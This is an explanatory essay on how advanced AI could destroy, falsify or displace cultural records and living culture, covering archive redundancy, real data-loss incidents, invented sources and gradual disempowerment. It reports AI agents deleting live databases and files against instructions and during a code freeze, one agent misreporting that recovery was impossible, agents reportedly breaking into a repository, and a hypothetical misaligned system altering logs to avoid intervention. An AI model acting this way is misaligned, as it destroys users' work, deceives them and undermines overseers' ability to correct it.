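# Cultural and historical loss as a catastrophic outcome of advanced AI

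## What is cultural loss, and how does it differ from extinction?

Cultural loss is the destruction, falsification or lapse of a people's art, records, languages, practices or shared memory while the people survive. It can happen to one village or, in principle, to all of humanity. Most writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is about whether AI could kill everyone or take control of the future away from people. AI could instead leave people alive but do lasting damage to what they have made, recorded and handed down.

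Suppose a handful of companies store most of the world's digitised archives, and all of them use AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own) to manage the storage. Over one spring, the agents delete a large part of the holdings and overwrite much of the rest with altered copies, which the backup systems then duplicate. A year later, the world's population is what it would have been anyway, shops are open and children go to school. But most of the twentieth century's newspaper back issues, broadcast recordings and court files are gone, and where two copies survive they often disagree, with nothing to show which is older. Printed books and paintings survive, and old people still remember a good deal. Historians can start rebuilding the record from these, but they don't know how much they will recover.

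*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not qualify if anyone survived. Cultural loss need not involve any deaths, as in the archive scenario. Conversely, *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records the idea that AI-led missions could place human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule, which would preserve something of humanity even if humanity on Earth ended.

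Cultural loss, unlike extinction, leaves survivors who can rebuild, make something new, or fail to notice that anything is missing. Every case therefore raises the question of whether people can regain what they lost, or something of equal value, and how long that would take.

### The parts of a culture

The *cultural record* is everything that stores culture outside living people, including artworks, books, archives, recordings, sites and data. *Living culture* is the languages, skills, customs and arts that exist because people practise and teach them. UNESCO's *What is intangible cultural heritage* (2011) makes much the same distinction, stating that heritage "does not end at monuments and collections of objects" but also includes oral traditions, performing arts, rituals and craft skills. The UNESCO convention on intangible heritage, as reproduced in the UK Government's *Convention Safeguarding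 Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2024), defines it as something that communities constantly recreate in response to their environment. Change alone is therefore not a loss; for example, singers who add verses to an old song have kept it going.

*Collective memory* is what a group shares and passes on about its past. The term comes from the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs, who argued from the 1920s on that even one person's memory depends on socialisation and communication with others. In *Communicative and Cultural Memory* (2008), the Egyptologist Jan Assmann divides collective memory into two kinds. Communicative memory is passed on through everyday talk, without the support of institutions, and normally reaches back no more than eighty years, the span of three generations who know one another. Cultural memory reaches back to the remote past, and groups keep it in texts, images, dances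 and rites, which institutions and trained specialists must preserve and perform. People in oral societies often know recent events from conversation and the origin of the world from ritual, but very little about the time in between. The anthropologist Jan Vansina called this the "floating gap", and it moves forward as each generation dies.

*Forms of Forgetting* (Assmann, 2014) distinguishes between canon and archive. The canon is the small set of texts, events and artworks that a society keeps repeating. The archive holds relics that nobody currently uses but that later readers may rediscover and put to new purposes. Assmann also points out that forgetting is the normal condition of societies. Grandchildren keep little more of their grandparents' lives than a photo, a recipe or an anecdote. If all such forgetting counted as cultural loss, the term would be useless for thinking about risk.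 The losses that matter here are much larger or faster than this ordinary turnover, or are imposed on people who would have chosen otherwise, though where to draw the line is a matter of judgement.

*Transmission* is the passing of culture from one person or generation to the next, for example through a parent talking to a child, an apprenticeship or a school lesson. It connects the other parts, since a record becomes living culture again only when someone learns from it.

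Any of these can fail while the others survive. A living culture can do without stored records. Erll, Nünning and Assmann (2010) observe in *Canon and Archive* that in oral cultures, memory extends only to what people perform. The Rigveda, the ancient Indian collection of hymns, is the best-known example of a fixed text that specialists preserved by memory alone. Records can also outlast the practice that produced them. Tablets survive in Linear A and B, the scripts of Minoan and Mycenaean Greece, although, as Jan Assmann notes, the scripts went out of use with the palace economy that needed them for bookkeeping. Collective memory can also shrink while the archive remains full, because human memory, unlike storage space, cannot grow without limit.

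Cultural transmission sometimes depends on very few people. In traditional Rwanda, specialists memorised the scripts of eighteen royal rituals and could be put to death for an error. According to Jan Assmann, only three notables knew all eighteen in full.

### Four cases of cultural loss

Sorting losses by what goes and what remains gives four cases.

- *Originals lost*: the original objects are gone and copies survive. A fire destroys a Picasso that a museum has photographed in detail. People still know what the painting looked like, but nobody can examine the paint or stand in front of the canvas again.
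- *Records lost*: the record is gone and living people remember what was in it. An ancient Egyptian temple library typically held no more books than its specialists knew by heart, according to Jan Assmann. If one had burned, the priests could have dictated the books again.
- *Transmission broken*: the records survive and the practice stops. Scholars can read ancient Egyptian inscriptions and Greek hymns to Zeus. No child grows up speaking the language, and hardly anyone prays to the god.
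- *Record falsified*: a false account replaces the true one and nobody detects it. In George Orwell's novel *1984* an archivist keeps rewriting old documents to suit the needs of the present. A reader who consults them finds a complete and consistent archive, and it is wrong.

A single event can produce several of these cases at once, as in the archive scenario, and one case can turn into something worse. When records are lost and only ordinary memory remains, people have roughly eighty years, the span of communicative memory, to write things down again before the last people who remember them die. Trained specialists who teach pupils can preserve knowledge far longer, which is how the Rigveda survived.

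Unlike other kinds of cultural loss, falsification leaves the survivors unaware that there is anything to repair. Aleida Assmann cites the Italian writer Umberto Eco's paradox that whoever tries to erase something draws attention to it. A name chiselled off a monument leaves a mark in the stone, whereas a good enough replacement would go unnoticed. She also gives a historical example of attempted falsification, the film that the SS commissioned in 1944 to present the Theresienstadt ghetto as an idyll. The world now knows that the film was a deception, but this is only weak comfort, because nobody would recognise a falsification that fully succeeded. The known failures are therefore little evidence of how often such attempts work.

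Each of the four cases may be temporary or permanent, and local or global. A people of two thousand can lose its language completely without anyone elsewhere noticing. Permanence is hard to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapsed civilisation's failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that it never will, and the same reasoning applies to a lost text or a lapsed craft. Someone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why the means of recovery are permanently gone.

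A *global catastrophe* seriously damages human well-being worldwide, though recovery may be possible. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an *existential catastrophe* as an event that either ends intelligent life that began on Earth prematurely, or permanently and drastically destroys its potential to develop well. People can live through an existential catastrophe under this definition, so the fact that everyone in the archive scenario is still alive does not settle which term applies.

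### How AI could be the cause

"Advanced AI" here means systems that institutions have deployed widely and that can work across many domains, use outside tools and carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision. Such a system need not be conscious, hostile or better than people at everything. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that its effects depend on what it can do, what its operators permit it to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. They add that when essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure, they can all fail at once. Archives face the same danger of common-cause failure, in which several copies are lost at once because they share a weakness, such as reliance on a single provider.

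Their paper traces catastrophic outcomes to misaligned systems, harmful human use, failures inside organisations, competitive pressure and the gradual loss of human agency. It covers extinction, collapse and disempowerment but does not discuss libraries. These causes can be applied to culture and slightly regrouped into four.

AI can destroy cultural records without anyone intending harm. Engineers might tell an agent to remove duplicate files, and the agent might misjudge what counts as a duplicate and spread the error to the backups before anyone checks. Accidents can also introduce falsehoods. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, a forum post on AI and cultural evolution, describes a small real example. In May 2024, Google's AI advised people to add glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stay on, an idea from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe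 and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article in support of the recipe. The post calls the episode harmless, but a false statement had acquired a respectable source without anyone planning it.

Deliberate human use is the oldest of the four, since rulers were erasing names from monuments long before computers. A government might direct an AI system to rewrite digitised newspapers, and the system would be working as its users intended. AI mainly changes how much labour this takes. Aleida Assmann observes that Orwell's novel dwells on the enormous effort of making the past disappear, and software that can edit a million pages consistently would remove much of that effort.

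An AI system might also pursue aims that its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. If a system's task goes better when nobody intervenes, it might alter the logs and reports that would lead people to intervene, and then other records that support them. Harm to the cultural record would then be a side effect of pursuing another goal. Whether a system would do this depends on its objectives and constraints as well as its capability.

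Gradual displacement may happen without any single identifiable event. People let AI systems write, translate, compose and teach because the results are convenient, and fewer of them learn to do these things themselves. Each choice can be reasonable. The archives may grow the whole time, even as living culture is lost because people stop passing it on.

These causes call for different remedies. Offline backups would help after a deletion error, but not when parents have stopped speaking a language to their children.

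### Where the idea appears in the literature

Few works treat cultural loss from AI as a distinct category. It is a marginal topic in existential-risk studies, the field that examines threats to humanity's whole future. Bostrom's chart of risk categories places both the destruction of one Picasso and the "destruction of cultural heritage" outside the area he marks as existential. The three endpoints that Sienicki and Sienicki assess are extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. They treat knowledge as a resource for rebuilding, since two catastrophes with similar immediate damage can lead to very different futures if only one of them spares knowledge and the capacity to reconstruct. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives culture a comparable role, as one of several systems through which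 people could lose their influence. A world that lost its literature but kept its engineers and elections would be hard to place in either of these two accounts.

Scholars of memory ask who shapes memory, a wider question than whether a record or a practice survives. *The new reality of memory* argues that generative AI both enables and endangers people's agency in making individual and collective memory. Verfassungsblog's *The Memory Machine* (2025) warns that language models may standardise collective memory and reduce its plurality, a form of homogenisation, which is a fall in the variety of what people write, make or believe. According to *Wherever there is AI there is memory* (Öhman, 2025), scholars usually imagine the danger as humanity losing control over its perception of the past to machines. Öhman proposes seeing AI less as an alien force acting on memory than as a way for the past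 itself to act.

Two coined terms come closer. ArtsHub's *AI erasure* uses its title phrase for the double risk that AI shapes human records and erases them, which covers the record but not living culture. The forum post *Is there a looming Cultural Omnicide?* claims that about 90% of mankind's culture could die "quite soon" if nobody steps in, because most cultures are missing from the data on which developers train language models. The post doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. Its main example is the Marubo, a people of two thousand in the Brazilian Amazon. It says their young people stopped learning traditional body painting within nine months of getting satellite internet. A commenter replied that the tribe was suing the *New York Times* over the article behind the story. Even if the story is accurate, it concerns online entertainment rather than training data, and a culture's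 absence from training data means only that AI systems will not carry it on.

Another commenter doubted the mechanism and expected that cultural omnicide would happen only if an AI that no longer needed humanity killed everyone. If that is right, the death of living cultures is not an AI risk separate from human extinction. The argument does not apply to archives, which a far weaker system could delete.

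## How could AI systems destroy or falsify the record of the past?

Those who think the record of the past is safe from AI usually argue that important records exist in many copies. A newspaper's back issues may be held in a dozen libraries, on microfilm and on several companies' servers, and anyone trying to destroy them would have to reach every copy. Having many copies offers less protection if a single event could destroy or corrupt them all.

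### Why many copies can fail together

Suppose an archive keeps *n* copies of a collection, and each copy has a probability *p* of being lost in a given year. If the copies fail independently, so that losing one makes losing another no more likely, the chance of losing them all in the same year is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 5, that is 1 in 10 billion. All numbers in this calculation are illustrative, not measurements of real archives.

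Real copies are seldom that independent. Five copies might sit with one provider, run on the same software or answer to the same administrator's password, and any of these leaves them open to common-cause failure. Let *b* be the share of failures that strike every copy at once. The collection now perishes if a common failure occurs, which has probability *b*·*p*, or if all the copies happen to fail separately. The total is about

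*b*·*p* + ((1 − *b*)·*p*)ⁿ

With *b* = 0.05, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is smaller than 1 in 10 billion, so the chance of losing every copy is about 5 in 10,000. That is five million times the chance for independent copies, even though 95% of the failures that hit any one copy do not affect the others. Reliability engineers use the same split, called the beta-factor model, for equipment such as backup generators.

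| Copies | Chance of total loss if all failures are independent | Chance of total loss if 5% of failures are common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 5 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | about 5 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | about 5 in 10,000 |

Most of the reduction in risk comes from the second copy. Copies beyond the third add almost nothing, because the common term does not depend on *n*. Moving one copy to a different provider or off the network can lower *b*, and cutting *b* from 5% to 0.5% would make total loss ten times less likely. If *b* stayed at 5% and the archive replaced any missing copies at the end of each year, the five-copy collection would have about a 5% chance of disappearing within a century, compared with 1 in 100 million if failures were independent.

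The formula overstates the risk by assuming that a common failure destroys every copy, when a real one usually spares some. But it also treats failure as random, which understates the risk from deliberate destruction. A person who wants a record gone, or a misaligned system with a reason to remove it, will look for the copies that remain.

For AI, the calculation suggests that the number of copies one mistake can reach matters more than how often agents make mistakes. An institution raises *b* if it lets the same agent manage its main storage and its backups. Ten institutions also raise *b* if they all use the same model to decide which files are duplicates, because the model may misjudge the same files in all ten. This argument applies ordinary reliability reasoning to AI, and nobody has yet measured *b* for the world's archives.

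### Two attacks and a fire

Criminals, hackers and a battery fire caused the best-documented recent failures at large record-keeping institutions. These failures show which weaknesses copies of records share in practice.

In October 2023 criminals attacked the British Library with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for unlocking them. They copied about 600 gigabytes of data and destroyed servers, according to *Learnings from the British Library Cybersecurity Report*, a summary on the library-technology blog DLTJ. The library had secure backups of its digital collections but, according to the business school IMD, lacked working infrastructure on which to restore them. A searchable catalogue came back online in January 2024, but many other digital services did not. Computer Weekly's *British Library opens up over ransomware attack to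 help others* put the cost of recovery at up to £7 million.

The attack also cut readers off from printed books. The British Library keeps part of its stock in automated vaults at Boston Spa in Yorkshire. In March 2024 it published an 18-page review of the attack, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024). Professional Security Magazine, reporting on the review, noted that the holdings in the vaults were still unavailable. When people can fetch a paper copy only with the help of a computer system, they lose access to it while that system is down.

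A year after that attack, hackers stole identifying information from more than 31 million accounts at the Internet Archive, the San Francisco nonprofit whose Wayback Machine stores past versions of web pages. A further attack took the site offline. The organisation said its archival material was safe, according to KQED's *Hackers Steal Information From 31 Million Internet Archive Users*. By 15 October 2024 users could again view saved pages, but Help Net Security's *Internet Archive data breach, defacement, and DDoS* (2024) noted that they could not yet save new ones.

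Even an outage that spares every stored file can leave a permanent gap in a web archive, because an archive that stops collecting for a week misses whatever people change or take down during that week. The Columbia Journalism Review puts the Archive's normal intake at about a billion web addresses a day. One nonprofit does a large part of this work for everyone, which is a reason to expect a high *b*.

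A battery fire on 26 September 2025 did more lasting damage than either attack. It broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that runs much of the South Korean government's computing. The fire affected 647 systems and destroyed 96 of them, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. The destroyed systems included G-Drive, where officials stored their work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup, allegedly because it was too large to copy. The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reported within a week that the government considered the drive unrecoverable.

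It is unclear how many people lost files. Government Technology reports that 125,000 officials used G-Drive, while Lee (2025), in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*, gives a figure of about 750,000. The higher figure may include all officials who were entitled to use the drive, not only those who did.

The other 95 destroyed systems had backups, according to Tom's Hardware. But none of the 96 had server disaster recovery, according to data from the office of Democratic Party lawmaker Yoon Kunyoung, cited in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*.

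Disaster recovery provides a standby system that can take over the work, whereas a backup is only a stored copy of the data. The British Library's copies were safe, but it had no working system to run them on.

In the calculation above, G-Drive's *n* was 1, so the loss of its records can be explained without considering common causes. Officials can reconstruct some of the material from memory, emails and other departments' files, but a historian who wants those working papers in 2080 will have much less to work from.

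### AI agents that have deleted data

AI agents have already destroyed data, though on a far smaller scale. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the programming-tools company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

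The agent's wrong answer may matter more for archives than the deletion, because an owner who believes the data are gone may stop looking or let the storage company reuse the space, making a temporary loss permanent. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the answer. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and improve its rollback systems.

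On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. It did so with a single command, in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. According to Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'*, the hosting provider, Railway, kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, which made this an almost pure case of common-cause failure. The founder, Jer Crane, had not known that the access key the agent used was powerful enough to delete anything.

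More than thirty hours later, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. He later confirmed that the data had been recovered. PocketOS nominally had backups, but its *b* for this command was 1.

Another agent deleted the means of recovery along with the files. A developer wrote on Reddit that he had asked the agent to repair some software using copies and to leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 pointers to the live files, and the agent treated them as ordinary folders when it cleaned up. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the agent deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. The clean-up also erased the stored contents of the project's local version history but not the index, so the developer could still list thousands of filenames but open none of the files. The story comes from one user's Reddit post, which has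 since disappeared from the site.

Only one of the reported cases involves a finished cultural work, and accounts of it conflict. The Swedish production company Mastiff lost the complete edit of a season of *The Challenge*, a reality competition show, weeks before its scheduled premiere on 22 November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". In both accounts, a backup system failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

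William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. By the time he returned, the agent had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He restored everything from Dropbox's version history, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*.

Baude and the Swedish editors could recover because the deletion didn't reach everything. It's hard to say how often agents do this sort of damage, since the cases that reach the news are sudden, total and embarrassing. An agent that dropped one file in a thousand from a collection of millions might go unnoticed for years. The incidents do show that agents with ordinary permissions sometimes delete things their users have told them to leave alone, and do it faster than anyone can step in.

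In all of these cases a user had given the agent access. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a major repository of AI models and datasets, in July. The breach is evidence that agents can get into such a repository without authorisation, but it is little guide to what they would do inside an archive.

### Sources that never existed

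Copies protect against falsification in a different way. If someone alters one copy out of five, it will differ from the other four, and a careful reader will at least see that something is wrong. This check doesn't work for an invented document, because there are no genuine copies to compare it with.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives historians of war and relief work use heavily, has already encountered sources invented by AI. Its *Important notice*, which Library Learning Space (2026) dates to December 2025, warns that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, describe documents that do not exist and even refer to imaginary platforms. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two plausible-sounding examples of invented sources, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

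The ICRC attributes the problem to the purpose of these systems, which is to generate content. Chatbots do sometimes reply that they know of no source, and one that can search a live catalogue can check, so the ICRC goes too far when it says these systems "cannot indicate that no information exists". But a reader cannot tell from the tone of an answer whether the system has checked.

Much of the resulting work falls to archivists. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, according to beSpacific's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*. Sarah Falls, who heads the library's work with researchers, says that it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. A published book leaves traces in many catalogues, so its absence from all of them is evidence that it doesn't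 exist, but a letter may exist only in one box that nobody has fully listed, and an archivist may have to open the box to rule it out.

The ICRC also felt the need to say that a missing reference does not mean the organization is withholding information. I think this is the more worrying part of the notice.

A user who trusts a chatbot and cannot find a document it invented may conclude that the archive is hiding the document, and so trust the archive's genuine records less.

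Anyone who checks the archive for an invented reference will fail to find the document. The reference comes closer to falsifying the record when an author prints it in a footnote and later authors cite that footnote, much as a newspaper article came to support the glue-on-pizza recipe. AI tools can also affect which documents survive. Library Learning Space mentions the concern that archives may use AI to choose what to keep and what to discard. Archivists have always had to discard most of what they receive, and a poor choice leaves no trace. If many archives used the same model, they might all discard the same kinds of material.

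### Invented history and false memories

*AI and the Holocaust: Rewriting History?*, a 2024 report that UNESCO published with the World Jewish Congress, reported that ChatGPT had invented a campaign of "Holocaust by drowning", in which Nazis supposedly murdered Jews in rivers and lakes, and that Google's Bard had made up quotations from witnesses. Specialists could recognise these inventions quickly because the Holocaust is among the most thoroughly documented events in history. Fewer people could recognise similar inventions about a massacre that left only a handful of documents.

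In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial publicly objected to Facebook pages posting AI-generated portraits of supposed victims of the camp. Some of the people who make such images may only want clicks, or may even mean to honour the dead. But viewers who learn that some of the portraits are fake have reason to doubt the real ones, and Holocaust deniers can exploit that doubt.

People who saw an event may not notice when a picture of it is wrong. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Synthetic Human Memories*. Their co-author Elizabeth Loftus is a psychologist known for showing that researchers can lead people to remember things that never happened. In her "Lost in the Mall" study, 25% of participants reported a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping mall, as did 35% in a larger replication. Researchers in such studies had to edit photographs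 by hand or interview each participant, and AI tools remove much of that work.

The team recruited 200 people in the United States and split them evenly into four groups. Everyone spent two minutes viewing 24 photographs of news events, daily life and documentary subjects, then two minutes playing Pac-Man. Next, they saw a second set of 24 items labeled as enhanced images. The control group saw the same photographs again. The second group saw the set after the researchers had used AI to edit 12 of the photographs, for instance by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The third saw the original photographs turned into five-second AI videos, and the fourth saw videos made from the edited set. Finally, everyone answered a question about each *original* photograph, such as whether the bride had been smiling.

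| What the group saw second | False memories, out of 12 | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs (control) | 2.27 | – |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.84 | 1.25 times |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.77 | 1.67 times |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 4.64 | 2.05 times |

The differences between the control group and the two groups that saw edited material were statistically significant. The control group averaged 7.94 correct answers out of 12, while the group that saw videos of edited photographs averaged 5.26. That group was also 1.19 times as confident in its false memories. The label did not prevent the effect, but the experiment cannot show whether it reduced the effect, because every group saw a label.

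Participants had two minutes to view 24 photographs, about five seconds each, and had no personal connection to them. Someone who saw soldiers fire on a crowd will remember it more firmly than a stranger's wedding picture. The participants also answered the questions within minutes, so the main result does not show whether the false memories last. The control group, which saw no edited pictures, still got about 19% of the answers wrong. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that edited images of protests could gradually change how protesters and observers remember the events, and so reshape collective memory. That is a reasonable conjecture, but the experiment tested only individuals' memory of pictures.

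Even so, the result weakens the assumption that witnesses' memories are independent of an archive and can therefore be used to check it. If witnesses keep looking at altered pictures from the archive, their memories may drift in the same direction as the alterations, and the two sources will then agree because the pictures changed the memories.

### States, and the few models that people ask

Governments often control original records and have a motive to change them. In March 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Pentagon had marked more than 26,000 images for removal in a purge of content about diversity. They included pictures of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, apparently because its name contains the word "gay". Errors from crude keyword matching made the purge easier to notice. A capable language model would probably have identified the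 intended targets more accurately and not flagged the bomber, so better AI would make such mistakes rarer and deliberate removal harder to detect.

A government that went further and rewrote old newspapers on its own servers could not alter copies outside its control, such as microfilm in a foreign university. Those copies would reveal the changes only if somebody compared the two versions, and most citizens have no reason to order microfilm from abroad to check an article that looks normal.

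It may be easier to influence what people hear about historical records than to destroy or alter the records themselves. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, reporters found that it declined to answer questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A refusal like this at least gives users a hint that something is being withheld, which a fluent but false answer would not.

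AI systems could falsify the record of the past without anyone intending it. If most people learn about the past by asking one of a few AI models, a mistake in one model reaches millions of readers in much the same words. In the past, a pupil's textbook, her grandmother, the local library and a television documentary might each have got different things wrong. Their errors were partly independent, so the disagreements gave her a reason to look further. Chatbots that share training data may agree and still all be wrong. This is another common-cause failure, but it affects readers' sources instead of an archive's copies. The concern raised in Verfassungsblog about standardised collective memory becomes more serious if the standard version is also false.

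Historians can repair this damage as long as the archive itself remains genuine, because they can go back to the documents and publish a correction. This becomes harder as AI-written accounts accumulate on the web, because web archives save them alongside everything else and developers may train later models on them. The genuine documents would still exist, but readers would need to know which ones to trust.

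### What stands between these events and a global loss

None of the incidents above came close to destroying the records of a whole country, let alone the world's. The largest permanent loss, in South Korea, affected one storage system in one building. The world's records are spread across many institutions with different owners, equipment and practices, and many are on paper.

Paper is a strong defence because software cannot delete it. An archivist at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted in February 2026 that researchers must work with original documents where no digitised copy exists. The ICRC is still digitising its holdings and prioritises series partly by how fragile they are and how often people consult them. An AI-caused disaster at such an archive would remove the scans and catalogues but leave the paper originals, which staff could scan again at considerable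 expense. A historian who suspects that a scan has been falsified could also expose it by checking the original, if she can travel to the archive.

Records that began as computer files, such as web pages, emails, most recent photographs and officials' working papers on G-Drive, have no paper original. Paper originals therefore protect the record of 1925 much better than that of 2025. A large AI-caused loss would probably fall hardest on the last few decades, for which people have the most material and perhaps see the least need to protect it.

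For these records, the nearest equivalent to paper is an offline copy, such as a tape on a shelf. An agent with full control of a network cannot reach the tape until somebody connects it, so offline copies lower *b*. But they have to be recent enough to be useful and old enough to predate the damage. Suppose an archive keeps each offline copy for ninety days and then records over it. If an agent starts altering files on 1 January and a reader notices in June, every remaining copy contains alterations. Baude noticed his loss straight after lunch, so his old versions were all still there. People tend to notice deletion quickly like this, but they may not notice falsification until the archive has recorded over every clean copy. Preservation vaults and digital fingerprints that reveal changes address parts of this problem.

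Living witnesses are the remaining defence. The Korean officials know roughly what their files contained, and the Swedish editors remember how they cut the season. Because witnesses are scattered, no single command can delete what they know. They can also contradict a false record even when it is complete and consistent, whereas a tape copied from the altered version would contain the same errors. But witnesses remember the gist of a document far better than its wording or figures, and edited pictures may change what they recall. For events more than about eighty years ago, almost no witnesses are left.

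## Could languages and living culture fade while the records survive?

Tapes and witnesses can protect a record, but they don't keep a language or a craft in use. A community could lose most of its living culture even with every archive intact, because its members found more convenient things to do.

### How culture might stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how this could happen. The paper is about the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, not heritage specifically, so part of what follows applies its reasoning to heritage.

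Culture has served people tolerably well so far because a custom, belief or song survives only if people take it up and pass it on, and a custom that ruins its carriers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American Protestant sect, required all members to be celibate, and only a handful remain. Harmful customs can still last, as foot-binding did for centuries in China, but no culture has been able to do without people altogether.

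AI could remove the constraint by taking over the roles people play. The printing press changed which books people read, but people still had to write them. An AI system can write a story, decide who sees it and discuss it with the reader. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper that builds on the same argument, calls these the displacement of production, selection and participation. Sahoo considers the loss of participation the most profound, because people work out what they value by talking to one another. A fourteen-year-old might enjoy reading an AI-written novel that an AI-run feed recommended and discussing it with an AI companion, without any other person taking part.

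The change could begin with people working alongside AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. These teams may win because they are faster, even if what they produce no longer reflects their human members' values.

Once AI systems make, filter and discuss much of what people see, the culture that spreads will increasingly be whatever those systems readily produce and repeat, whether or not it helps any human community last. Kulveit and colleagues also expect cultural change to speed up, which would give societies less time to recognise harmful patterns and develop habits that guard against them.

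Sahoo gives a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users and journalists published their conversations with it, adding to the text that developers use to train later models. Researchers found that they could prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. Sahoo concludes that this training loop, rather than people, spread Sydney. That seems overstated, since people drew the persona out and wrote about it because it fascinated them.

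In the extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture stops being a meaningful category. People would still be alive, and some might still sing or pray, but most of the stories, arguments and norms that shaped the world would pass between AI systems, with people as an occasional audience. This could happen even if libraries kept their records intact.

### Would people let it happen?

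The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that AI may dominate the supply of culture while people still control the demand. It argues that if people keep most of the wealth, AI systems will make what people choose to pay for. The post accepts that AI will exploit some people's weaknesses, but predicts that those people will do visibly badly, so others, including the next generation, will copy those who chose better. It does not claim to settle the matter.

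This is a fairly strong argument about power, but it does less to rule out cultural loss, because a tradition can end even while customers get everything they ask for. Parents in Brittany who pay for an excellent AI storyteller in French fully control demand, and their children may still never hear a story in Breton. Demand also depends on money, and a people of two thousand has little of it.

Another answer to the critics, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, objects that they rely on one part of society to rescue another. They trust the state to regulate the economy and culture to hold the state accountable. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but the post argues that all these systems weaken together because each comes to rely less on people.

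Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. Because societies interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, he finds it implausible that they would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. There is some evidence for this, since American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI.

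Sahoo expects resistance to fail particularly in culture. Workers notice when they lose their jobs, but culture shapes what people want, and people whose wants have changed may not feel that they have lost anything. If so, public contentment is very weak evidence that nothing has been lost, which also makes the claim hard to test. Campaigners for minority languages are a partial counterexample, because they have noticed a larger culture displacing the one they live in.

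Matthew Barnett suggests in a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good, and compares it to aristocrats' loss of influence during the Industrial Revolution. However, the comparison concerns power and does not show what would happen to languages or songs.

### Models in which shared knowledge shrinks

The argument so far is qualitative, but Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulates a narrower process in which people stop looking for unusual knowledge because AI makes ordinary knowledge so easy to get. He calls the result *knowledge collapse*. The term covers what people think is worth knowing as well as what they can access, so a full archive that nobody visits counts as neglected knowledge.

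The simulation represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Each of 25 people repeatedly chooses to learn traditionally, through AI, or not at all. A traditional learner draws a sample from the whole curve. Learning through AI takes less effort, but the sample comes only from the middle of the curve, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge.

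People in the simulation get a larger reward when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, and they learn from past rounds which source was more rewarding. When everyone neglects the tails, rare knowledge becomes more valuable, which gives some people a reason to go back for it. But every ten rounds a new generation arrives and assumes that the existing public knowledge is all there is.

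Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap.

| Price of learning through AI | Distance from the truth after nine generations |
|---|---|
| Same as traditional learning | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

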